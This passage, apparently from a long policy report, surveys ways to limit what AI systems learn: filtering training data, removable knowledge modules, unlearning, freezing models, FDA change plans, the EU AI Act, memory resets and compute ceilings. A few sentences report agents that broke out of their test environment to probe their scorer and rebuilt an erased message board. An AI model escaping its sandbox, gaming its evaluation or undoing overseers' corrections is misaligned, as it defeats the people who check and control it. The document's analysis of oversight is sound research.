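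Schmidhuber takes the opposite approach and lets the machine rewrite or delete its own proof searcher. He argues that this is safe because a proof that a change is good already accounts for all the later changes it leads to. That ends the regress in theory, but safety then depends on the original axioms and utility function. If people find a mistake in them after the machine has deleted its proof searcher, they may have no way to make it reconsider.

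A gate outside the system is the more prudent choice, but it also needs protection from the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went outside their test environment partly to find out how their scorer worked. A gate should therefore run on a separate computer, where the system can submit proposals but can't read or alter the tests. Zhang and colleagues ran their programs under restrictions of this kind, and the model that edited the programs never changed, so the results don't show how well a gate would withstand a system that tried to get around it.

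Developers can build such a gate with existing tools, and an outside inspector could check that it exists, that the system has no access to it, and that the records match the version in use. Checking that the tests measure the right things would be much harder. For some actions, a simpler safeguard is possible. Zhang and colleagues also tried a guard that checked permission at the moment of each action, whatever the program had decided. None of the 288 programs was acting without permission at the end, although 35 had other faults, such as leaving permitted work undone. The guard needed no information about how the programs had changed, but it did need an environment that recorded which actions were permitted. No such record exists for whether a piece of advice is harmful or a scientific result is dangerous.

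## Withholding subjects from a learner

An update gate can't identify dangerous advice about viruses, but a developer can try to ensure that the system knows too little about viruses to give it. The three ways to do this are leaving the subject out of the training data, removing the knowledge after training, and building a system that learns only one task.

Such limits matter most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, but someone who has the weights can switch off that screening and train the model further (fine-tuning).

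### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could keep a model ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. Their procedure had three steps:

1. A language model listed technical terms from 24,453 documents on such biology.
2. Software searched all the training data for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few to need a closer look, and stayed in.
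3. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled examples, scored the remaining documents, and the software discarded those above a threshold.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% of those in a smaller set used at the end of training. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

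The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They first removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance, yet they showed no loss in unrelated subjects, reading or common sense.

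O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the withheld material, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best protections added after training. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands. They expect suitable data to be harder to get. The harmless test and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

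Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, trying to withhold medicine while keeping biology in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as their largest model trained with document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth to match their largest model trained with token removal. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no measurable effect on other non-medical subjects.

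In a separate comparison, Rathi and Radford removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters made the models even worse at medicine, but also worse at everything else.

The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to regain normal performance in medicine as a model treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the model treated after training, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies used different subjects, models and measures, so no single figure describes how durable filtering is.

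*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. Between steps of training on filtered text, they adjusted the model's weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. A model with a billion weights then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made models worse at the text they were meant to learn, though less so in larger models.

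### Confining a subject to removable parts

A filter can remove harmless text along with the subject it targets. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A more lenient setting would keep more of the harmless text but also let through more of the hazardous text.

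Their alternative is to let the model learn the subject in a part that developers can delete. They trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text, and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. The researchers switched the reserved part off for some of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

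This method tolerates missing labels because unlabelled text on the subject also tends to change the reserved part once that part has begun to specialise. In a smaller experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million.

The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, as did a model trained after strict filtering. A model treated after training needed 13 million. The method made training on general knowledge about 5% or 6% less efficient.

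In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models of up to 5 billion weights. Switching a module off gave nearly the same result as filtering its subject out of the training data. A developer who wanted five versions of a model could get them from one training run instead of five.

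When half the labels were missing, a model with the modules off did as well on the withheld subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, while a model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model after 85%. Switching off the modules therefore worked better than filtering when labels were poor, but the model still knew a good deal about the withheld subjects. Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens per subject, and expect that a better-equipped attacker could recover some of the knowledge.

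Both methods require training a new model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted three existing models instead. These models contain many small sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight experts to each layer, trained the router to send hazardous text to them, and then deleted the added experts. They also slightly altered the remaining weights to suppress the hazardous knowledge that was left. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge that each model answered correctly, where guessing scores 25%.

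| Model and subject | Original | After deletion | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83 | 32 | 43 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 79 | 34 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 58 | 28 | 27 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 59 | 26 | 30 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 51 | 29 | 34 |

Removing biology lowered scores on a broad academic exam by 4 to 6 points, and removing cybersecurity lowered them by 1 to 2.5. Removing cybersecurity also lowered Gemma 4's score on school mathematics problems from 71% to 54%, although further training reversed most of that drop.

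For the last column of the table, Jin and colleagues did the further training with the extra experts attached, so the experts absorbed much of the new hazardous knowledge before they were removed. Somebody who downloads the model without those experts would be training the remaining weights, so the column doesn't show what an outsider could do with the published model. The results are more relevant to a company that wants to keep improving a model, offer the full version to vetted researchers and publish the reduced one.

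### Removing knowledge after training

Machine unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it fails on a chosen subject. One common method trains the model until text on that subject produces meaningless activity in some of its layers. Unlearning is attractive because it takes far less computation than training a new model.

The knowledge usually comes back. Jin and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods, some of which ruined the model. Among those that left it usable, the methods that had removed the most biology knowledge lost most of that effect after ordinary fine-tuning on text that left out the life sciences. Cybersecurity knowledge also returned, but less completely. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites research concluding that existing methods mainly obscure knowledge rather than remove it. The newer technique in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against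 Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduces how much knowledge returns, but some still does.

Unlearning can still be useful for a model on a company's own servers, where users can't change the weights, but it is weak protection for a model whose weights are published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists durable removal of knowledge as a research goal, along with shared filters for training data.

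### Whether a strong learner gets around the limit

The main objection to all these methods is that a strong general learner can learn a subject without being taught it, by looking it up, piecing it together from scattered information or working it out from what it already knows. If so, withholding subjects works worst for the most capable systems, which are the ones people worry about most.

The evidence supports the objection about looking things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. Adding a protection that disrupts how a model processes hazardous text largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They point out that a person who can search for a passage can also read it, so the model adds little. That is a good answer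 for single facts, but it is less convincing when the hard part is finding and combining twenty relevant papers, which is the kind of work people give to agents with search tools. A company can control which sources its own system may search, but not which sources a model can search when people run it on their own computers.

Some evidence also suggests that models can learn from a few scattered examples. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. In their experiments, even a small increase in the filter's error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. They warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

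It is less clear whether models can work out a withheld subject. If larger models could easily do so, filtering should set them back less than smaller ones. Rathi and Radford found that it set larger models back more, in tests of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works, which any text can teach, while larger models gain more from the details of a subject, which filtering removes.

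This result is encouraging, but it compares each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Suppose filtering cuts the effective training compute on the withheld subject by a factor of 50 for a model trained with 1 unit of compute, and by a factor of 5,000 for a model trained with 1,000 units. The two models would then do as well on that subject as unfiltered models trained with 0.02 and 0.2 units. The reduction factor is 100 times greater for the larger model, yet that model still does better on the subject than the smaller one. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to the compute used in their original training.

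These models are also far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and most of the tests measured how well they predicted text or answered short questions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

Whether withholding a subject keeps a system from learning it probably depends on where the knowledge comes from. The dose at which a drug becomes toxic has to be measured, so a system that has never seen the result must look it up, estimate it from similar drugs or do the experiment. But a system that understands programming can find a flaw in a computer program by reading and running the code. Withholding texts on cybersecurity lowers a model's score on questions about cybersecurity, but it may do little to stop a model that programs well from learning to break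 into computers.

### Subjects that can and can't be fenced off

O'Brien and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why filtering works on some things and not others. Technical facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can find most of those documents. A tendency, such as writing abuse or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise facts. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model must have seen some bad behaviour to recognise it.

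*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* makes the same distinction between scientific domains and propensities, and adds that filtering narrow scientific topics hasn't produced durable protection either. This may be because the surrounding field stays in the training data and supplies much of what the filter removed. If so, developers would have to withhold that field too, which would make the model even less useful. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, biology and health questions made up 15% of the broad exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost marks, a loss that people who develop vaccines would notice.

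None of these experiments tried to withhold persuasion or planning, but filtering would probably fail for both. Advertisements, sermons, court speeches and many novels show people persuading each other, and every recipe is a plan. A filter that removed all such text would leave very little to learn from. A model could also learn to persuade without such text, for instance from people's ratings of its answers.

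The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering effective against some capabilities but difficult at scale, because it is expensive and error-prone, the internet contains many languages, and harm depends on context. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, the companies that mentioned filtering for harmful content had not said precisely what they removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names broad categories, including sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for future work.

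An inspector couldn't read a whole training set, but could fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless related material and measure how quickly its knowledge of the withheld subject returns. This test requires access to the weights, and it doesn't cover a rival developer who trains on everything.

### Systems for a single task

The strictest way to limit subjects is to build a system that learns only one task, like MENACE or the thermostat. This works well when the task comes with its own data and a clear measure of success. The system is safe only if its task is safe, since a program that learns only how to find flaws in other people's software is still dangerous.

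Narrow training makes a program much less useful for tasks that involve language. A program that answers patients' letters has to understand whatever patients write about, including their jobs, families and holidays. Roland and colleagues tried an earlier design with a separate module for each subject and no shared core. It performed poorly when some subjects had little data, because each module had to learn the basics of language from its own subject's data alone.

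*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters that select training text for quality, not safety, when computing power is plentiful and data is scarce. It found that models benefited even from documents with randomly shuffled words. A developer who restricts training to one task gives up most of what a model can gain from text that looks useless.

Cost also gives developers a reason to build general systems. A company with fifty tasks can maintain fifty systems, each with its own data and tests, or buy access to one general model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that general-purpose models are useful because their knowledge is so broad. A voluntary rule favouring single-task systems would therefore put the companies that followed it at a disadvantage. People can also connect narrow systems, and the combination may be able to do things that none of its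 parts could.

Drexler's distinction between learning and competence allows a compromise, in which a general learner produces narrower systems for people to use. Roland and colleagues propose something close to this. They apply the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the permissions its task requires. A hotel's booking assistant would run with the virology and cybersecurity modules switched off, while a vaccine laboratory's system would have the virology module on. This approach loses much less usefulness than training a separate system for each task, but it can withhold only the subjects that developers have put into modules. The booking assistant would still have any skill in persuasion and planning that the shared core had learned.

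## Restricting learning after release

A system that lacks a dangerous skill at release may still learn it in use. The usual safeguard is to let the system learn before release, then freeze it and allow only reviewed changes after that. Makers of medical devices have worked this way for years. Developers of language models also freeze the weights, though partly for commercial reasons.

Freezing a model's weights keeps its safety tests up to date and makes faults easier to handle, since developers can reproduce a fault, repair it once for everybody and restore the earlier version if the repair fails. An inspector can easily check that the weights are frozen by using standard software to compute a short fingerprint of the tested file and comparing it with that of the file in use. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. This check works only if the company gives access to its servers,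 and it does little for open-weight models.

Because a frozen system keeps every ability it had at release, people still depend on the tests before release to find the dangerous ones.

### Locked and adaptive software

In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divided medical software into two kinds. A "locked" algorithm doesn't change with use and always gives the same result for the same input. An "adaptive" algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get a different reading in June than in May.

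The FDA also split adaptation into two stages, learning and updating. During learning, the software works out how to change, for example from new cases in its training database. The update happens when the new version goes into use. Review can take place between the two stages, so a rule that requires it can let learning continue and delay only the update.

Under the older rules, a maker had to apply to the FDA again whenever a software change significantly affected the device's performance or safety. That suited products that changed every few years, but a program that improved significantly every week would have needed a new application every week. The FDA acknowledged that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive" technologies, and said that the AI devices it had authorised were typically locked, meaning they did not change with use.

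The FDA's definition of "locked" fits a program that classifies scans better than a chat assistant. Language models usually choose among likely words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers even though no weight has changed. If an assistant saves notes, those notes may also change its later answers. Such a product isn't locked by this definition, even if its developers describe the model inside it as frozen.

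### Changes agreed in advance

In 2022 Congress gave makers an alternative to repeated applications, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain three parts:

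- **A description of the modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes and the performance it expects from each. It also states whether people or software will make them, and whether all copies of the device will change together or each site's copy will change separately.
- **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It includes the scores that a new version must reach and the steps that keep test data apart from training data.
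- **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, against the device as it was before any of them.

Comparing each change with the unchanged device guards against small losses that add up.

FDA slides from January 2025 describe an invented program that highlights possible cancers in live images of a patient who has been given an imaging drug. The plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. If a retrained version works 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, it can go straight into use, and the maker only has to document the change. The maker has to apply again for a version that works with a different dose of the drug, because the plan doesn't mention doses. A planned change must also keep the device within its original intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new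 authorisation, so neither the device nor its maker can lower the required accuracy on its own.

A plan may include changes that software makes automatically, which the National Law Review equates with continuous learning. But a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The maker has to know in advance what kind of change it wants and how to test it. That is feasible for a program that answers one medical question, but nobody could do this for everything a general assistant might learn in a year.

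### An authorised device

Fibresolve, from the company IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The first version reads only chest scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that IMVARIA developed under its authorised plan. It adds a network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the first version makes the diagnosis alone.

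The plan required the new version to meet the minimums set for the original, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the program identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Testing also had to show that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

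| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 34 of 83 | 37 of 83 |
| Other patients correctly cleared | 188 of 217 | 191 of 217 |

The new version passed, although the improvement is small enough that it could be due to chance. Among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. The first version was tested on the same 300 patients, which makes the comparison fair, but if the company tests every later version on them too, it may choose designs that happen to suit those patients.

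Fibresolve did not learn from its use in hospitals. The developers trained the new network on the same group of patients as the original. The approved plan covered one change that people had designed, so its success shows that reviewers can handle planned improvements, but not that they could handle a device that keeps learning from its patients.

### Devices that stay the same

Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan. The researchers could not identify what deterred makers. Some may have had no changes in mind, and others may have preferred to apply again when they needed to.

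*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical AI on the market is still generally locked after authorisation. A locked device can perform worse over time even though it stays the same, as the dam controller did after the forest fire. A hospital may buy new scanners or start treating older patients, and the program then receives images unlike those it learned from. The FDA's database of harmful events doesn't capture this decline, because nobody has to report a gradual loss of accuracy as an event.

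Afdideh and colleagues built software to watch for such changes. It compares each retrained version with a fixed standard and either approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians or rejects it. It also raises a separate alarm if the version in use has a problem. When the researchers fed it badly corrupted data, it rejected the new version and raised the alarm about the old one. A hospital in that position would have no version it could trust, so freezing the old one would not help.

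They also tested whether the software could tell patients of one hospital from those of another. With batches of 500 patients, it detected the switch every time and raised no false alarms. But it detects only changes in the incoming data, so it would miss the change if the same symptoms came to indicate a different disease.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps diagnose patients. It allows these systems to keep learning after release, under two conditions that concern learning directly.

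Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased output shapes the data it later learns from. Suppose a hiring program learns from the careers of people a company has employed and starts with a slight preference for graduates of one university. Managers follow its advice, so most new employees come from that university, and most of the successful careers in the next round of data belong to its graduates. The data don't show how rejected applicants would have done. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and to take suitable measures against any loops that remain. For instance, a company could interview some applicants at random, whatever their score. The article doesn't limit how much or how fast a system may learn.

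Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone sells it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment are exempt. This is close to the FDA's approach, but the Act leaves open how precisely a provider must describe the changes. If "the system will improve its accuracy by learning from new patients" is enough, the exemption covers almost any change.

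Commentators disagree about how much the exemption offers. Afdideh and colleagues write that no EU instrument yet sets up an equivalent to the FDA's plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* treats such plans as already allowed under the AI Act, and says a proposed reform would also add them to the EU's law on medical devices. For now, the cost of a new assessment often leads makers to sell devices whose models never change. The reform would help only with changes that makers can foresee.

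None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Keeping a person in the loop

Medical regulators control products that somebody wants to sell. Gordon Worley proposes a much broader rule in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, using a distinction from control theory. In an open-loop system, the outputs don't affect the inputs, so the system can't revise its plan in light of the results. In a closed-loop system, the outputs come back as inputs. An open-loop paper clip machine stays as good as its designers made it, whereas a closed-loop one can detect that it is making too few and adjust.

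Worley argues that open-loop AI is less likely to threaten humanity's survival, because people must be involved in every improvement and can apply their judgement about what matters. He would restrict AI that can change its behaviour without a training process that involves a person. He thinks this would most likely take the form of a moratorium on autonomous systems that leave people out, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. He guesses that this would make us perhaps 20% safer, but gives no calculation.

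He compares the two kinds of system to two ways of launching nuclear weapons, one automatic and one that leaves the final decision to a person. The comparison supports requiring human approval for actions rather than limiting learning, because having a person approve each launch would make an automatic launcher safer whether or not it learns. Approval of actions and approval of learning are different safeguards, and a system may need either or both.

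Worley concedes that no physical system is perfectly open-loop, because its outputs always affect the world a little and the world affects its inputs. He also concedes that a closed-loop system could be mistaken for an open-loop one until it was too late to control it, and that open-loop systems still improve with people's help and may become dangerous that way.

His most serious concession is that somebody can join open-loop parts into a closed loop. Suppose a bakery uses one frozen model to suggest oven settings and another to score photographs of the loaves. A short script saves the best settings so far in a file and passes them to the first model each morning. Neither model changes, but the bread improves from week to week. The bakery as a whole has a learning system, even though an inspector who examined each model would find nothing to object to.

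Stored memory raises the same difficulty inside a single product. Worley gives the example of a language model whose weights never change but whose behaviour changes with the contents of its memory or context window. The model alone is open-loop, but the product as a whole is closed-loop.

A rule could cover both cases by applying to everything that lasts from one task to the next, including files, notes and scripts. But a wider rule also covers more harmless systems. A plain thermostat, for example, is a closed-loop system because it heats a room and then measures the room's temperature, but it doesn't learn. One reader of Worley's proposal pointed out that factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and some ovens use them this way too. Engineers keep these systems safe by restricting how far, how fast and in which direction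 they may adjust. A developer could limit a learning system in the same way. For instance, if a dam controller estimates how fast water rises, the developer could let it change that estimate by no more than 10% a month.

Another reader suggested counting a system as closed-loop only if it receives some evaluation of its output as input. That would exempt a chatbot that merely rereads the conversation so far. It would also exempt an agent that keeps notes on how it did a job without rating the result, even though such notes alone can make an agent less careful.

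### Limiting memory

If a frozen model can adapt through memory, developers can limit this by resetting the memory. In the strictest version, an assistant starts each conversation from the same state and can't consult earlier ones. When asked about such models, Worley agreed that they are in a sense open-loop. He thinks they are safer because they have less feedback to respond to, and so fewer opportunities to behave unexpectedly outside their training conditions.

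A reset is easy to do and to verify, since the tester and the user both start from a known state. It works only if it erases everything the system has stored. An agent with access to email can find last week's messages in the outbox, and one that writes code can read its own comments. Even a complete reset only returns a system to the state in which the trouble began, so the trouble can recur. The agents that attacked Hugging Face soon replaced the message board that OpenAI had erased.

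Wiping memory at the end of each session does little to limit learning if a session lasts three weeks, as it may for agents that keep working after the user has left. Limiting the length of a session, or the number of tasks an agent may complete before a reset, would solve this. Frequent resets would also have deleted the memory of the refund that started the simulated customer-service agent's bad habit, though another refund could have had the same effect.

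Developers can also limit memory without erasing all of it:

- **Separate memories.** Each user's notes stay with that user, so one bad lesson can't spread to everybody.
- **Expiry.** A note disappears after, say, 30 days unless somebody renews it.
- **Approval.** The agent can read its permanent memory, but a person has to approve each addition.

Approval comes closest to the FDA's approach, and it is practical on a small scale. If an agent proposes 200 notes a day and a reviewer spends a minute on each, reviewing them takes over three hours. A company with a thousand such agents would need hundreds of reviewers, or another model to do the reviewing. Reviewers may also miss the notes that matter. For example, "The customer was satisfied after a refund" is true and useful, and looks no more suspicious than a note about an address.

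### What freezing costs

Another of Worley's readers objected that his proposal gets its safety mainly "from crippling its capabilities". Worley replied that most proposals for AI safety policy do this, and that he was offering a measure governments might adopt to become slightly safer, not a way to build safe AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses saxophone lessons to explain the drawback of restricting learning in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. A student who has never played tries the instrument, writes down what she has learned and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes, tries to play and adds to them. Patel argues that however many students take part, none of them will play well at the first attempt, because the experience has to build up in one brain. For the same reason, he doubts that an AI restricted to written notes could do a whole job as competently as a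 person.

The example counts strongly against using notes as a substitute for learning in weights, but less strongly against freezing. With machines, unlike the students, a developer can collect recordings of every lesson, train one model on all of them, and replace every earlier model with this one, which already has the skill. The model would be frozen while in use but could still improve with each release.

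This arrangement makes the model slower to correct and less suited to each user. A model that is updated every three months will repeat a mistake for up to three months. It will also learn what most workplaces have in common more easily than what is particular to one office, and many companies won't want to send their records to a developer for training. These problems are mostly an annoyance in an assistant that drafts letters, but in a medical program whose patient population is changing, delay can mean missed diagnoses, so a rule that makes updates too slow is also dangerous.

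Patel also expects continual learning to change how companies compete. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February but did not release it publicly until June. If models learned mainly from use, that delay would have meant four months of lost experience, and a competitor with a weaker model could have caught up by releasing it earlier. Companies would therefore have a reason to shorten the period before release, when most safety testing now takes place. Voluntary freezing would become more important but harder to sustain.

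### Whether to write the rules now

Patel concludes that governments should not lock in safety rules yet, partly because we can't know what the technology will look like in even a year. Many proposals assume that a company trains a model, checks it and then releases it. If the model changes every day as it learns from millions of working sessions, there is no longer a distinct point before release at which to check it. If governments want safety evaluations at all, he says, monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense.

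Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor, points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn, Will Our Regulations Be Able to Keep Up?* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 single out some models by the computing power used to train them. That figure becomes a worse guide to what a model can do if the model gains abilities afterwards. An audit before release has the same weakness, and if every user's model develops differently, there may be as many models to audit as users.

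He also raises a problem about responsibility. Suppose a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent uses it for months in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but could hardly have foreseen it, and the developer, who understands such risks best, no longer controls the model. Rules that focus on a company's conduct during development, which some scholars prefer to rules about models, would not cover this change either.

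Wilf-Townsend thinks governments could monitor systems continuously, examine individual users' versions, place some duties on users and intermediaries, or regulate how developers allow their models to change. Each option has drawbacks. Continuous monitoring of a personal assistant, for example, lets somebody see what people tell it. He doesn't conclude that governments should wait, and he warns against building rules on the assumption that the technology will never get that good.

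Patel's own figures make the number of separate versions look more manageable. A set of weights runs efficiently only while it serves thousands of streams of text at once. He roughly estimates that a person with a full set of personal weights might use computing power a hundred times less efficiently than a large organisation would. If that holds, regulators would face separate versions at big companies long before they faced one for every person. The estimate doesn't apply to forms of learning that need less computing power, such as small added sets of weights or stored notes.

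Patel has a good argument against tying the law to a single test before release, but the inspections he proposes are themselves a rule that a government could adopt now. At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, a model would go through about 430 versions between quarterly inspections, or about 144 between monthly ones. Inspectors would therefore also need a record of every update, a copy of each version and a test that each version had to pass before release. These requirements apply equally well to a model that never changes, so writing them early risks little even if continual learning turns out to be hard.

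The history of the FDA's plans is also a reason not to wait for the technology to settle. The agency took more than five years to get from its discussion paper, in April 2019, to its first final guidance, in December 2024. Congress wrote only the general mechanism into law. The details are in guidance, which the FDA says does not bind the agency or the public, and which it reissued in August 2025. A short law with details that officials can revise is much less likely to entrench an outdated approach than a statute full of technical thresholds.

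The FDA is now considering a larger change. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chat assistants. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, reports that the agency may model approval on the training of doctors, with examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. It is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device makers, notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice. The approach suits a program whose mistakes a doctor can notice and correct, but it is a very poor fit for a system that could help somebody build a weapon, because monitoring would reveal the new ability only after somebody had a chance to use it.

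## Slowing or stopping self-improvement

Rules about release don't cover a model that a company keeps internal, even though the company can use it to build the next one. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratory. A limit on this kind of self-improvement has to apply earlier, either to the computing power used in training or to the research itself.

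### Counting training compute

A ceiling on training compute would limit how many operations anybody may use to train one model. Developers can estimate how many operations a model will need from its design. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the gradients. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

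An outsider can estimate the number of operations in a training run from the hardware. One of Nvidia's H100 chips sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in a long run. Ten thousand of them would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, while a hundred would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁵. Large training runs therefore require thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which use a lot of electricity, so compute is much easier to count than ideas or code. The count becomes less reliable if a developer spreads a run over many sites or rents chips under several names.

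A law that sets a compute threshold also has to say which operations count toward it. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the operations a model performs when it answers a question. Its count therefore doesn't include the computation many recent models use to improve their answers by reasoning at length before they reply.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act limits how large a model a company may train, as long as the company fulfils certain duties. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations and, in the passages quoted by METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires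 large developers to publish and follow a framework that defines thresholds for catastrophic risk. A ban would make the training run itself illegal, however careful the company was. Lawmakers can therefore set a fairly low threshold for duties, since the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake would only have to do some testing and paperwork, whereas a ban at the same threshold would stop the model altogether.

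### How better methods erode a ceiling

A ceiling on operations doesn't fix what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

effect of the same compute = g^t × its effect today

If efficiency triples each year, the same compute does 27 times as much after three years, or 216 times as much if efficiency grows sixfold each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fit under a ceiling of 10²⁵ after about two years at the lower rate and about 15 months at the higher one.

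Both rates are uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain per year. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of about 5.3 to 1.8 times. The data ended in 2023, and performance was measured by how well models predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also assume a threefold yearly gain, but their review includes a tenfold estimate. A sixfold gain lies between those two figures, so it is better treated as a plausible fast case than as a measurement.

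The table shows how far a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall in three years to keep models at the same level.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effect of the same compute after three years | Ceiling needed by then |
|---|---|---|
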